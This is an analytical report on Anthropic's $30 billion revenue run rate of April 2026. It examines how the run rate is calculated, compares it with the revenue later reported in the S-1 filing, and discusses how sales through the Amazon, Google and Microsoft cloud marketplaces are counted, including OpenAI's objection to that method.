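# Anthropic's $30 billion revenue run rate of April 2026

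## What Anthropic announced on April 6, 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops and sells Claude, a family of AI models. On April 6, 2026, it announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue (also called run rate, annualized revenue or, loosely, ARR) is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Anthropic was then a private company and did not publish accounts, so outsiders had little to check the figure against until October and November 2026, when it released quarterly results to sell shares on the stock market.

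### What Anthropic sells, and to whom

Dario and Daniela Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to found Anthropic in 2021. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, most of its revenue comes from charging customers for how much they use its models. Developers connect their software to Claude and pay by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. In late 2026, Opus 5.5, one of the stronger models, cost $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. Usage fees brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Individuals pay $20 a month for the basic paid plan and up to $200 for higher usage limits, and companies buy seats for their staff.

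Claude Code, a programming tool, shows why usage can grow so quickly. When a developer describes a bug or a new feature, the tool calls the model many times as it reads the code, edits files and runs tests. A customer's bill can therefore multiply even if its number of users stays the same.

The customers are mostly businesses. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts their share at 80%. This figure describes who pays, while the 79% above describes how they pay. Claude is much less common among the general public. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of US internet users to use it weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini.

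Many of these businesses buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells AI models to its cloud customers, and never deal with Anthropic directly. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came this way. The same three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply it and compete with it, which complicates almost every figure about its business.

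### The post

Anthropic (2026) gave the $30 billion figure partway through a post about compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. It announced an agreement with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom's help. Companies measure large amounts of compute by the electric power it draws. Anthropic expected the capacity to start coming online in 2027, nearly all of it in the United States. It said the deal expanded its November 2025 pledge to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and that Amazon remained its main cloud provider.

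Anthropic discussed revenue in one four-sentence paragraph of the announcement, writing that its "run-rate revenue has now surpassed $30 billion". It added that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis", up from more than 500 in February.

So both claims are run rates. A company that started using Claude heavily in March could count among the 1,000 without having paid anything near a million dollars. Likewise, Anthropic had not received $30 billion. A run rate of $30 billion a year is $2.5 billion a month, and a few weeks of sales at about that pace would be enough to produce it.

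Recognized revenue is the revenue a company books for a past period under US accounting rules (GAAP). It can differ widely from the run rate when a business is growing fast. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, while its recognized revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion, according to the filing figures in Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The run rate was higher because it reflects only the end of the year, and sales in December were much larger than in January.

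An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls a later Anthropic run rate "a forward-looking projection". That seems slightly off, because the number is calculated from recent sales and becomes a projection only when a reader assumes that those sales will hold up for twelve months. But many readers do assume that, and the word "annualized" encourages them to.

The post left out most of what a reader would need to check the figure. Anthropic did not say which weeks or months of revenue it had scaled up to a year, what method it used, how it counted sales through cloud marketplaces, or whether it was making a profit. A formula emerged at the end of May, when Willison (2026) quoted one from Reuters Breakingviews, which attributed it to an unnamed source. Anthropic used the figure to justify a purchase of computing capacity. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, called the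 deal "our most significant compute commitment to date" and tied it to the company's growth.

### What journalists added

Anthropic's post does not give the size of the deal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026), published the same day, puts it at about 3.5 gigawatts. It also reports a condition that Anthropic had not mentioned. Broadcom said that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026), published the following day, gives the same figure and adds that Anthropic was already receiving 1 gigawatt in 2026.

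SiliconANGLE wrote that more than 1,000 customers were spending at least $1 million "each year", omitting that the spending was annualized. It also quoted Anthropic as describing "remarkable growth" in its customer base, while the post on Anthropic's website says "exponential growth". Either the outlet misquoted the post or Anthropic edited it. The difference is small, but it is a reason to check the original wording.

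The other detail is the claim that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. The post does not mention OpenAI, and neither of these two reports compares the companies' revenue. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, quotes a December 2025 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "maybe even the most likely world" that his company's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. By June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as ahead "on multiple fronts", starting with valuation. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion, while OpenAI's last valuation, by Garfinkle's account, was $852 billion. A higher valuation does not establish higher revenue, so the revenue claim needs separate evidence.

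### The setting in spring 2026

Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors on February 12, at a valuation of $380 billion including the new money. That $30 billion is unrelated to the run rate of the same size. In its post on the funding round, Anthropic put its run rate at $14 billion. The run rate had therefore risen by about $5 billion in the first six weeks of the year and by at least $16 billion in the next eight.

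Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the US government. The Pentagon had classified the company as a "supply chain risk" after a standoff over the safety limits on its models, and Anthropic had warned that this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. SiliconANGLE reported that, the week before the post, Anthropic told a judge in San Francisco that more than 100 businesses had contacted it with doubts about continuing to work together. SiliconANGLE took the new run rate as a sign that the dispute had hurt growth less than people feared. That is plausible, but revenue can grow quickly even while some customers leave, and Anthropic published nothing about how many had left.

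Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents on June 1, and OpenAI did the same on June 8. Garfinkle warned at the time that a confidential filing "is still a maybe", since a company can withdraw it without the public learning why, but Anthropic went ahead.

### The S-1, and which of its figures an auditor has checked

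An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, before it sells shares to the public. It contains financial statements under GAAP, a description of the business and a long list of risks. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it, so the company has a strong reason to be careful. Anthropic did not have to be as careful in its April post, which has no equivalent of this sentence from the filing, quoted by Prokerala: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates".

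Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026, with accounts up to June 30. Until then, outsiders had learned of its quarterly revenue only in pieces, as when Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported one quarter's total in August. Two amendments matter here:

- On November 2 Anthropic added its results for the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue of $16,956 million for July to September, up from $11,555 million in the three months before.
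- On November 10 it added a price range for the shares and a new run rate of about $81 billion for the end of October, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported. By then the April figure was well out of date as a measure of Anthropic's size.

An independent auditor has checked only some of the numbers in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SEC rules require a company of Anthropic's size to include three years of audited annual results, so an auditor has examined the revenue for 2023 ($41 million), 2024 ($386 million) and 2025 ($4.6 billion). The interim statements for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo points out. The filing's cover also carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

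Anthropic announced the run rate on April 6, in the first week of the second quarter, and its results for both the first and second quarters of 2026 are unaudited. The first audited results to cover those months should come with its annual report for 2026, sometime in 2027. The run rate is even less standardized than the unaudited results, because GAAP does not define it and each company chooses its own method. Unaudited GAAP results in an S-1 are still much better evidence than a sentence in a post, because accounting rules determine what counts as revenue and the company is legally responsible for what it reports.

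### The share sale

Anthropic priced its IPO shares at $83 each on November 18, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier, and enlarged the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed that day at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the $81.3 billion sale a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June.

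When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported a larger final total. The banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the proceeds to about $93.5 billion before fees. About $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price. They included Google and Broadcom, the two partners in the April computing deal.

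None of this confirms the April figure. Buyers in November were paying for what they expected Anthropic to earn, and they had two quarters of newer results. Some investors stayed away. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

### Questions to settle before relying on the figure

A reader who wants to use the $30 billion figure has to answer several questions in order. For example, a comparison with OpenAI is of little use until the reader knows what each company counts as revenue.

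1. How did Anthropic turn a few weeks of sales into a yearly figure, and does the revenue it later recognized for those months bear it out?
2. When a customer bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, did Anthropic count the full price or only the share it kept?
3. Had Anthropic really passed OpenAI in revenue?
4. Had any earlier company grown this fast from a similar size?
5. Who was paying, and what would have kept them from stopping?
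6. What did the computing behind the revenue cost?
7. How much did the chip and cloud suppliers gain, given that several of them also own part of Anthropic?
8. What did Anthropic, and AI companies generally, still leave undisclosed?

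## How the run rate is computed, and how to check it

Anthropic adds two amounts to get its run rate. It takes the consumption fees of the last 28 days, meaning the charges that depend on how much customers use its models, and multiplies them by 13. It then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, both take this definition from the share-offering documents. As a formula:

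run rate = 13 × (consumption fees, last 28 days) + 12 × (subscription fees, one month)

A 28-day window is practical because it always contains four weekends, when businesses presumably use Claude less. Calendar months have between 20 and 23 working days, so a figure based on them would vary even if usage on a typical working day stayed the same. Thirteen windows make 364 days, so the method understates a full year by about 0.3%. Multiplying a calendar month by 12 would count 372 days of usage for March and 336 for February.

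### The formula applied to $30 billion

Anthropic did not publish the split between usage and subscriptions for April. Usage brought in 79% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, so an 80/20 split is a reasonable assumption. On that basis:

- Usage accounts for $24 billion of the run rate. Dividing by 13 gives about $1.85 billion of consumption fees in 28 days.
- Subscriptions account for $6 billion. Dividing by 12 gives $0.5 billion in a month.

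So roughly $2.35 billion of actual sales stood behind the $30 billion. The assumed split hardly matters here, since 70/30 would give $2.37 billion.

Anthropic did not explain how it annualized the spending of the 1,000 largest customers counted in its April post. If it used the same multiplier, a business needed to use about $77,000 worth of Claude in four weeks to count as spending $1 million a year.

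### Whether Anthropic used this formula in April

No public document shows that Anthropic used the formula for the April 6 figure. On May 29, Willison (2026) described the usual method as multiplying the most recent month's revenue by 12. On May 31 he quoted the earliest known version of Anthropic's formula, a leaked description obtained by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, and he later added a link to it from his earlier post. The leaked description matches the definition that Anthropic published in the autumn.

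Anthropic seems unlikely to have changed its method between early April and late May. Multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12 would also have given a similar answer. A much shorter window would be more worrying, because a company that multiplies one week's revenue by 52 can wait for a good week. First-quarter revenue is some evidence against this, as the calculations below show.

### What can distort the figure

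Anthropic attached several caveats to the $81 billion run rate it published in November. According to Ehsan's summary, the figure does not replace GAAP revenue, is not a forecast and has not been independently verified. Holidays can affect it, and it can include money from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage policies. Anthropic also warned that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply. The April post had none of these warnings, although most also apply to the April figure. Some of these effects can be roughly estimated.

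A single strong month can inflate the run rate, since every extra $100 million of usage inside the 28-day window adds $1.3 billion to it. Willison relayed an Axios story in which an anonymous consultant described a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. Willison multiplied this by 12 to get $6 billion of run rate. Anthropic's multiplier of 13 would give $6.5 billion, more than a fifth of the April figure, if all the spending fell inside one window. The story appeared in late May, and nobody has linked it to the April window. But a similar mistake by one customer could add that much to the run rate, even though the customer would presumably fix it the following month.

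This kind of distortion shows up when the next quarter's recognized revenue lags the run rate. The most recent jump can't be checked this way yet because Anthropic has not reported fourth-quarter revenue. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October, or 14% in one month.

Holidays lower usage, and the formula multiplies the shortfall by 13. The window behind the $9 billion figure for the end of 2025 presumably included Christmas, so that figure may be a little low, which would make the growth to $30 billion look slightly larger than it was. The April window probably included Good Friday and most of the Easter weekend, which would have made the growth look smaller. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure either effect without daily sales figures.

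The summer figures are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions claims that seasonal effects reduce usage in those months. But it also points to stronger competition from OpenAI and to several Claude models that users disliked, which seem at least as likely to explain a slowdown of that size.

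Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue so far in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That share of $30 billion would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, though the share in March and April alone could have been higher or lower.

This money is harder to detect than an unusual month. Anthropic's estimate is a share of its revenue, so the money is in both the quarterly accounts and the run rate, and comparing the two will not reveal it. It would show up only as lost sales once Anthropic cut those customers off.

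Multiplying recent sales by 13 also means assuming that prices will hold. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. Higher usage more than made up for the loss.

Growth has the opposite effect from most of these. The run rate is an average over four weeks, so if sales are climbing throughout, it is lower than the pace on the day of the announcement. In spring 2026 this effect was probably larger than any of the others, and allowing for it is the main step in reconciling the run rate with the accounts.

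Anthropic's revenue is hard to forecast, even from the quarterly figures in its S-1. Cape Fear Advisors, who write an investment newsletter, used those figures to project revenue for next year. They got about $82 billion by carrying the third-quarter slowdown forward, and at least $193 billion with each of the growth rates they had measured in the filing. Anthropic offered no forecast. It warned that growth would not continue at comparable rates and added, in a passage Prokerala quotes, that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

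### First-quarter revenue looks too low

Anthropic recognized $4,731 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That is its first-half revenue ($16,286 million) minus its second-quarter revenue ($11,555 million), both of which Rijo gives from the filings. The result agrees with earlier leaks. Kwok, in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, reported $4.8 billion in May, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* gave $4.73 billion from documents Bloomberg had seen.

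Multiplying Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion by four gives about $19 billion, far below the $30 billion run rate. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap alone doesn't show that Anthropic inflated its run rate. The $19 billion figure reflects the average pace from January 1 to March 31, while the April run rate covered about four weeks ending in early April. If sales were growing quickly, the pace in those four weeks should be much higher than the quarter's average. The question is whether the growth Anthropic reported is enough to explain the gap.

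Willison lists three run rates that Anthropic had published by then: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on February 12 and $30 billion on April 6. If sales grew at a steady percentage rate between each date and the next, they grew 1.03% a day for the first 43 days, a rate that doubles sales about every 67 days. Over the next 53 days they grew 1.45% a day, which doubles sales every 48 days.

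With the growth rates in hand, it is possible to add up the sales for each day of the quarter. If the run rate goes from R₁ to R₂ over a period of d days, revenue in that period is:

revenue = (R₂ − R₁) ÷ ln(R₂ ÷ R₁) × d ÷ 365

where ln is the natural logarithm. The part before the last multiplication is the average run rate over the period, and d ÷ 365 is the fraction of a year that the period covers.

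This gives $1.33 billion from January 1 to February 12. The run rate would have reached $27.5 billion by March 31, and the 47 days from February 13 to that date give another $2.58 billion, for a total of $3.9 billion.

So the sum is about $0.8 billion below the $4.73 billion in revenue that Anthropic recognized. If the published run rates had been too high, the sum should have been higher than the recognized revenue.

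### Dating the run rates correctly

The shortfall comes mostly from treating each run rate as the pace of sales on the day Anthropic announced it. A figure based on 28 days of sales is closer to the pace in the middle of that period, about two weeks earlier. At 1.45% a day, sales grow by about 22% in two weeks.

Moving each figure back 14 days dates the $9 billion run rate to December 17, the $14 billion run rate to January 29 and the $30 billion run rate to March 23. The results below use the same calculation and assume that growth continued at 1.45% a day for the last eight days of March.

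| Month in 2026 | Estimated revenue | The same pace for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| January | $1.04 billion | $12 billion |
| February | $1.36 billion | $18 billion |
| March | $2.31 billion | $27 billion |
| First quarter | $4.71 billion | $19 billion |

The total is within 1% of the $4.73 billion that Anthropic recognized. March accounts for almost half of it, which is why the quarter annualizes to only $19 billion. On the same assumptions, sales on April 6 were running at nearly $37 billion a year, so the announced $30 billion was already somewhat low.

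A match this close is partly luck. Anthropic rounded the figures it published ("about" $9 billion, "surpassed" $30 billion), and nobody outside the company knows the exact windows or whether growth between the dates was smooth. The calculation also applies the 28-day window for usage to subscriptions. The closeness of the match matters less than how much the result changes when these assumptions change.

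| Assumption | Implied first-quarter revenue |
|---|---|
| Steady percentage growth, run rates dated to the middle of a 28-day window | $4.7 billion |
| Sales rise in a straight line between the dates | $4.9 billion |
| The April window ended on March 31 | $5.0 billion |
| All three run rates came from one week of sales | $4.1 billion |
| Run rates dated to the day of the announcement | $3.9 billion |
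| The April run rate was really $24 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Revenue that Anthropic recognized | $4.73 billion |

Each row changes one assumption from the top row. If we assume sales stopped growing after March 23, the total falls by only about $0.04 billion. Raising or lowering the year-end figure by $0.5 billion changes the total by about $0.02 billion.

The row for one-week windows is the evidence, mentioned above, against a very short window. If Anthropic had been multiplying single weeks by 52, the published run rates would imply revenue of only $4.1 billion for the quarter. This suggests a longer window but doesn't prove it, because uneven growth between the dates could make up the difference. The row for $24 billion tests whether the April figure was exaggerated. If the true figure had been $24 billion and the two earlier ones were right, Anthropic should have recognized about half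 a billion dollars less revenue than it did.

The earlier figures could also have been wrong, but the accounts allow a rough check on the first of them. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, and the amended filing gives $1.38 billion for the third quarter. Subtracting both from the year's $4.6 billion leaves about $2.06 billion for the fourth quarter, give or take $0.05 billion because the annual total is rounded. That averages $8.2 billion a year. Revenue had grown by about half since the previous quarter, so one would expect a run rate of about $9 billion by late December. This check is more reliable than the one for 2026 because an auditor has examined the annual total.

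The comparison shows that the $30 billion and the $4.73 billion are consistent without any special explanation. However, Anthropic supplied both sides of the comparison, and its 2026 quarters are unaudited. The comparison also cannot reveal anything that would inflate the run rate and the accounts equally, such as revenue from rule-breaking customers or counting the full price of sales made through cloud companies.

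### What happened in the next two quarters

A company selling at a constant pace of $30 billion a year would book $7.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic booked $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 54% more than that, and $16.956 billion in the third. Its revenue from April through September therefore came to $28.5 billion, almost as much in six months as a $30 billion run rate would produce in a year. At October's pace, the total since the start of April would have passed $30 billion within the first two weeks of that month.

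This makes the April figure look low in hindsight, but it is little evidence that the method is reliable. If customers had cut their spending in May, the same formula, applied just as honestly, would have given a figure that Anthropic never reached.

The same reconciliation gives a looser fit for the second quarter. Anthropic said in late May that its run rate had crossed $47 billion earlier that month, and it reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July. If the crossing came in mid-May, adding up daily sales as before gives $12.1 billion for the quarter, about 5% more than Anthropic recognized. The difference would disappear if the crossing came in the last week of May, and would grow to about 11% if it came on May 1. Because the result depends this much on the assumed date, the near-perfect match for the first quarter should not be given too much weight.

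The gap between run rate and annualized revenue shrank as growth slowed, which is what we would expect if growth caused it. First-quarter revenue annualized to $19 billion, while the run rate a few days after the quarter ended was $30 billion. Third-quarter revenue annualized to about $68 billion by Ehsan's calculation, and the run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion. When a run rate is far above four times the latest quarter's revenue, a reader can check whether the company has been growing fast enough to justify it. If sales were flat, a large gap would be a serious warning sign.

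### Doubts that the revenue was real

Some people did not believe the April figure. Willison says Ed Zitron, a writer known for criticizing the AI industry, was "extremely skeptical" of it. Willison disagreed with those who dismissed such figures because they came from Anthropic. He reasoned that the company had included its run rates in announcements of investment rounds, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. He thought Anthropic was even less likely to lie when it would eventually have to disclose the real numbers in its S-1.

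The argument about investment rounds applies a little less directly to the April figure, which Anthropic published in a post about buying compute. But investors put in the $65 billion the following month, when the $30 billion claim was already public and they had every reason to ask about it. The argument about the S-1 has held up better, because Anthropic did publish its accounts, and they contain the revenue that the run rates implied.

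The claim seemed implausible at the time because people are used to companies whose total past sales are many times their current annual pace. By the annual totals that Prokerala lists, Anthropic had earned about $5.0 billion in revenue in its entire history by the end of 2025, more than nine-tenths of it in that year. Three months later, it reported a run rate of $30 billion, six times that total.

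Adding the monthly estimates above to revenue from earlier years gives a lifetime total of about $7.4 billion at the end of February 2026 and $9.7 billion at the end of March, or $9.8 billion using the revenue that Anthropic recognized for the quarter. The run rates therefore imply a lifetime total in the single-digit billions during March, so such a total is not evidence against them. When sales double every seven weeks, most of a company's lifetime revenue is very recent. Even within 2025, the last quarter brought in about 45% of the year's revenue.

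Harrison Rolfes, who covers Anthropic and OpenAI as an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither company was "reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit" (one by any of the four largest accounting firms). His objection applies to any run rate, since GAAP does not define one, and it does not settle whether the underlying sales were real.

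The audited total for 2025 is the strongest evidence on that question, and it appears to have been stable. Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*, reported the same $4.6 billion from a confidential draft Anthropic prepared in June, four months before the public filing. Cash flow provides some evidence for 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Invented sales, or sales to customers who never pay, would not bring in cash. Operating cash flow is an imperfect test, though, because it also rises when customers pay in advance or when a company takes longer to pay its suppliers.

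Kwok accepted the first-quarter revenue but wrote in May that it would be "dangerous" to infer that Claude's popularity would last, given early signs that companies were tiring of AI. At the time, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. The actual figure was $11.555 billion, and revenue rose again in the third quarter, so any such fatigue had not reduced Anthropic's total sales by the end of September.

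## Counting sales made through cloud companies

Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in both its accounts and its run rate. In April 2026 an OpenAI executive claimed that this practice added about $8 billion to the $30 billion run rate. The cloud companies' reported cut suggests that it added only $2 billion to $4 billion.

### One sale, two revenue figures

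Suppose a business buys $100 worth of Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $16. Under gross reporting, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and records Amazon's $16 as an expense. Under net reporting, it books only the remaining $84. The table assumes that Anthropic's other costs for the sale come to $70.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Amazon's cut, recorded as an expense | $16 | none |
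| Other costs (assumed) | $70 | $70 |
| Operating profit | $14 | $14 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 14% | 17% |

Anthropic ends up with the same money either way, but gross reporting makes its sales look larger and its profit margin look smaller. The choice matters most to investors who value a young company at a multiple of its revenue, since they would put a higher price on the same business if it reported gross.

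Anthropic records the cloud companies' cut as a sales and marketing expense, so it doesn't reduce gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service). If $50 of the $70 above went to running the model, Anthropic would report a gross margin of 50%. Under net reporting the margin would be about 40%, because the same $50 would be deducted from $84 of revenue.

### The principal-or-agent rule

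Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from customers, a company's role in a sale determines which method it must use. A principal provides the product or service itself and books the full price. An agent arranges for someone else to provide it and books only a fee or commission. A shop that buys shoes and resells them is normally a principal, while a website that lists other people's shoes for a 10% commission is normally an agent.

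The test has two steps:

1. Identify exactly what the customer is buying. Here that is presumably the use of Claude.
2. Decide who controls it just before it reaches the customer. Control means being able to direct how the service is used and to receive most of the remaining benefit from it.

It is hard to tell which company controls a service that a computer delivers in seconds. ASC 606 therefore lists three signs of control, none of which is decisive alone: having the main responsibility for delivering the service, bearing the loss if something bought in advance goes unsold, and being free to set the price.

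If Anthropic is the principal in a $100 marketplace sale, the cloud company is its sales agent and Anthropic books the full $100. If the cloud company is the principal, it is in effect buying Claude from Anthropic and reselling it, and Anthropic books only what the cloud company pays.

Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language article by 龙 on Reuters' reporting about a draft of the S-1, gives this reasoning and adds that Anthropic can contract directly with the customers whose payments the cloud companies collect.

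The risk of unsold capacity seems to support the same conclusion. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, write that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which makes its near-term costs largely fixed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), relaying reporting by The Information, describes Anthropic as paying Amazon to run the models it sells through Amazon. If that is right, Anthropic bears at least part of the loss when customers buy less than it planned for.

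The case against Anthropic rests on the customer relationship. Many customers find Claude through their cloud provider and pay that provider's bill. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says the test is who really controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic looks weaker on the relationship than on delivery. But collecting the money is not one of the three indicators in ASC 606, and Anthropic's position seems reasonable overall.

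Anthropic's audited revenue for 2025 includes marketplace sales at full price, so an auditor has accepted this method for at least one year. The SEC could still question it while reviewing the S-1. Axios expected the SEC's correspondence with Anthropic to include the company's justification. The SEC normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a share registration takes effect, which here means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

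### Why OpenAI counts differently

OpenAI sells its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and treats Microsoft as the main provider in those sales. According to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), when a customer buys $1 worth of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts its cut of about 20 cents as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar.

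OpenAI also gave Microsoft 20% of its own revenue but reported that revenue before deducting Microsoft's share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarizes a comparison The Information published in March 2026. A $100 sale made directly by OpenAI therefore counted as $100, even though $20 went to Microsoft, while a $100 sale on Azure counted as $20.

The same summary gives Anthropic's run-rate formula about two months before the leak that Willison quoted, which makes it more likely that Anthropic was already using the formula on April 6.

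McKenna told Axios that "two companies with the same business model" can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and on the case they make to the SEC. Patience describes both methods as permissible and both companies' positions as defensible. That is fair, but the companies can't choose freely between the methods, because each has to justify its method from its own contracts.

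Those contracts probably do differ. OpenAI would have little reason to accept 20 cents of each dollar if it also had to pay for the servers, so Microsoft presumably pays to run the models it sells on Azure. Anthropic pays that cost itself and keeps about 84 cents of each dollar, so "net revenue" can mean very different shares of the customer's bill at the two companies.

### Denise Dresser's memo

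On April 12, 2026, six days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, sent employees a strategy memo. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* reported that she called Anthropic's run rate "inflated". According to The Decoder, she objected that Anthropic was grossing up the revenue it shares with Amazon and Google, counting their part as its own. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* reported that she put the overstatement at about $8 billion, which would reduce the $30 billion to $22 billion and leave Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI.

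Dresser was writing to OpenAI's staff about its main competitor, which is a reason to check her estimate but not to dismiss it. She was right about Anthropic's method, which was already public. The Information had described it in March, and *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) had discussed it two days before the memo. Dresser added the $8 billion figure, but neither Gizmodo nor *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (Nusca, 2026) reports how OpenAI calculated it.

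Anthropic had no immediate comment for Axios. It responded after Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. According to 龙, Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and recognizes gross revenue because it is the principal in these transactions. This defends the method without establishing how much it affects reported revenue.

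### Testing the $8 billion

The size of the adjustment depends on two numbers:

adjustment = run rate × share sold through marketplaces × share of those sales that the cloud companies keep

The first unknown is the marketplace share. Strauss and O'Reilly put it at "more than 40%" and link to Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 2, which gives 44%. On a $30 billion run rate, 44% is $13.2 billion. The cloud companies would have to keep about 61% of that for Dresser to be right.

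But 44% is probably too low for April. Strauss and O'Reilly do not say which months it covers. The amendment extended the accounts to September 30, so the likeliest period is the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of the year, from the original S-1. The two figures fit together if the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter:

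- 44% of nine-month revenue ($33.2 billion) is $14.6 billion.
- 48% of first-half revenue ($16.3 billion) is $7.8 billion.
- The difference, $6.8 billion, is 40% of third-quarter revenue ($17.0 billion).

The share rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, the year before the announcement. It was 48% for the half-year around the announcement, so 48% is the better assumption for early April. At that share, marketplace sales would be $14.4 billion of the $30 billion, and the cut needed to reach Dresser's figure would fall to about 56%.

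The actual cut was much smaller, at least in 2025. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion, or 16%. The Information had expected about $360 million for the year, according to PYMNTS. At 16%, the fees on a $30 billion run rate would have been $4.8 billion even if Anthropic had sold everything through the cloud companies.

PYMNTS also reports fees of $1.3 million for 2024. That is hard to believe, because it would be about 1% of that year's marketplace sales of roughly $124 million. Either the terms changed completely in 2025 or the figure is wrong, so the estimates here do not use it.

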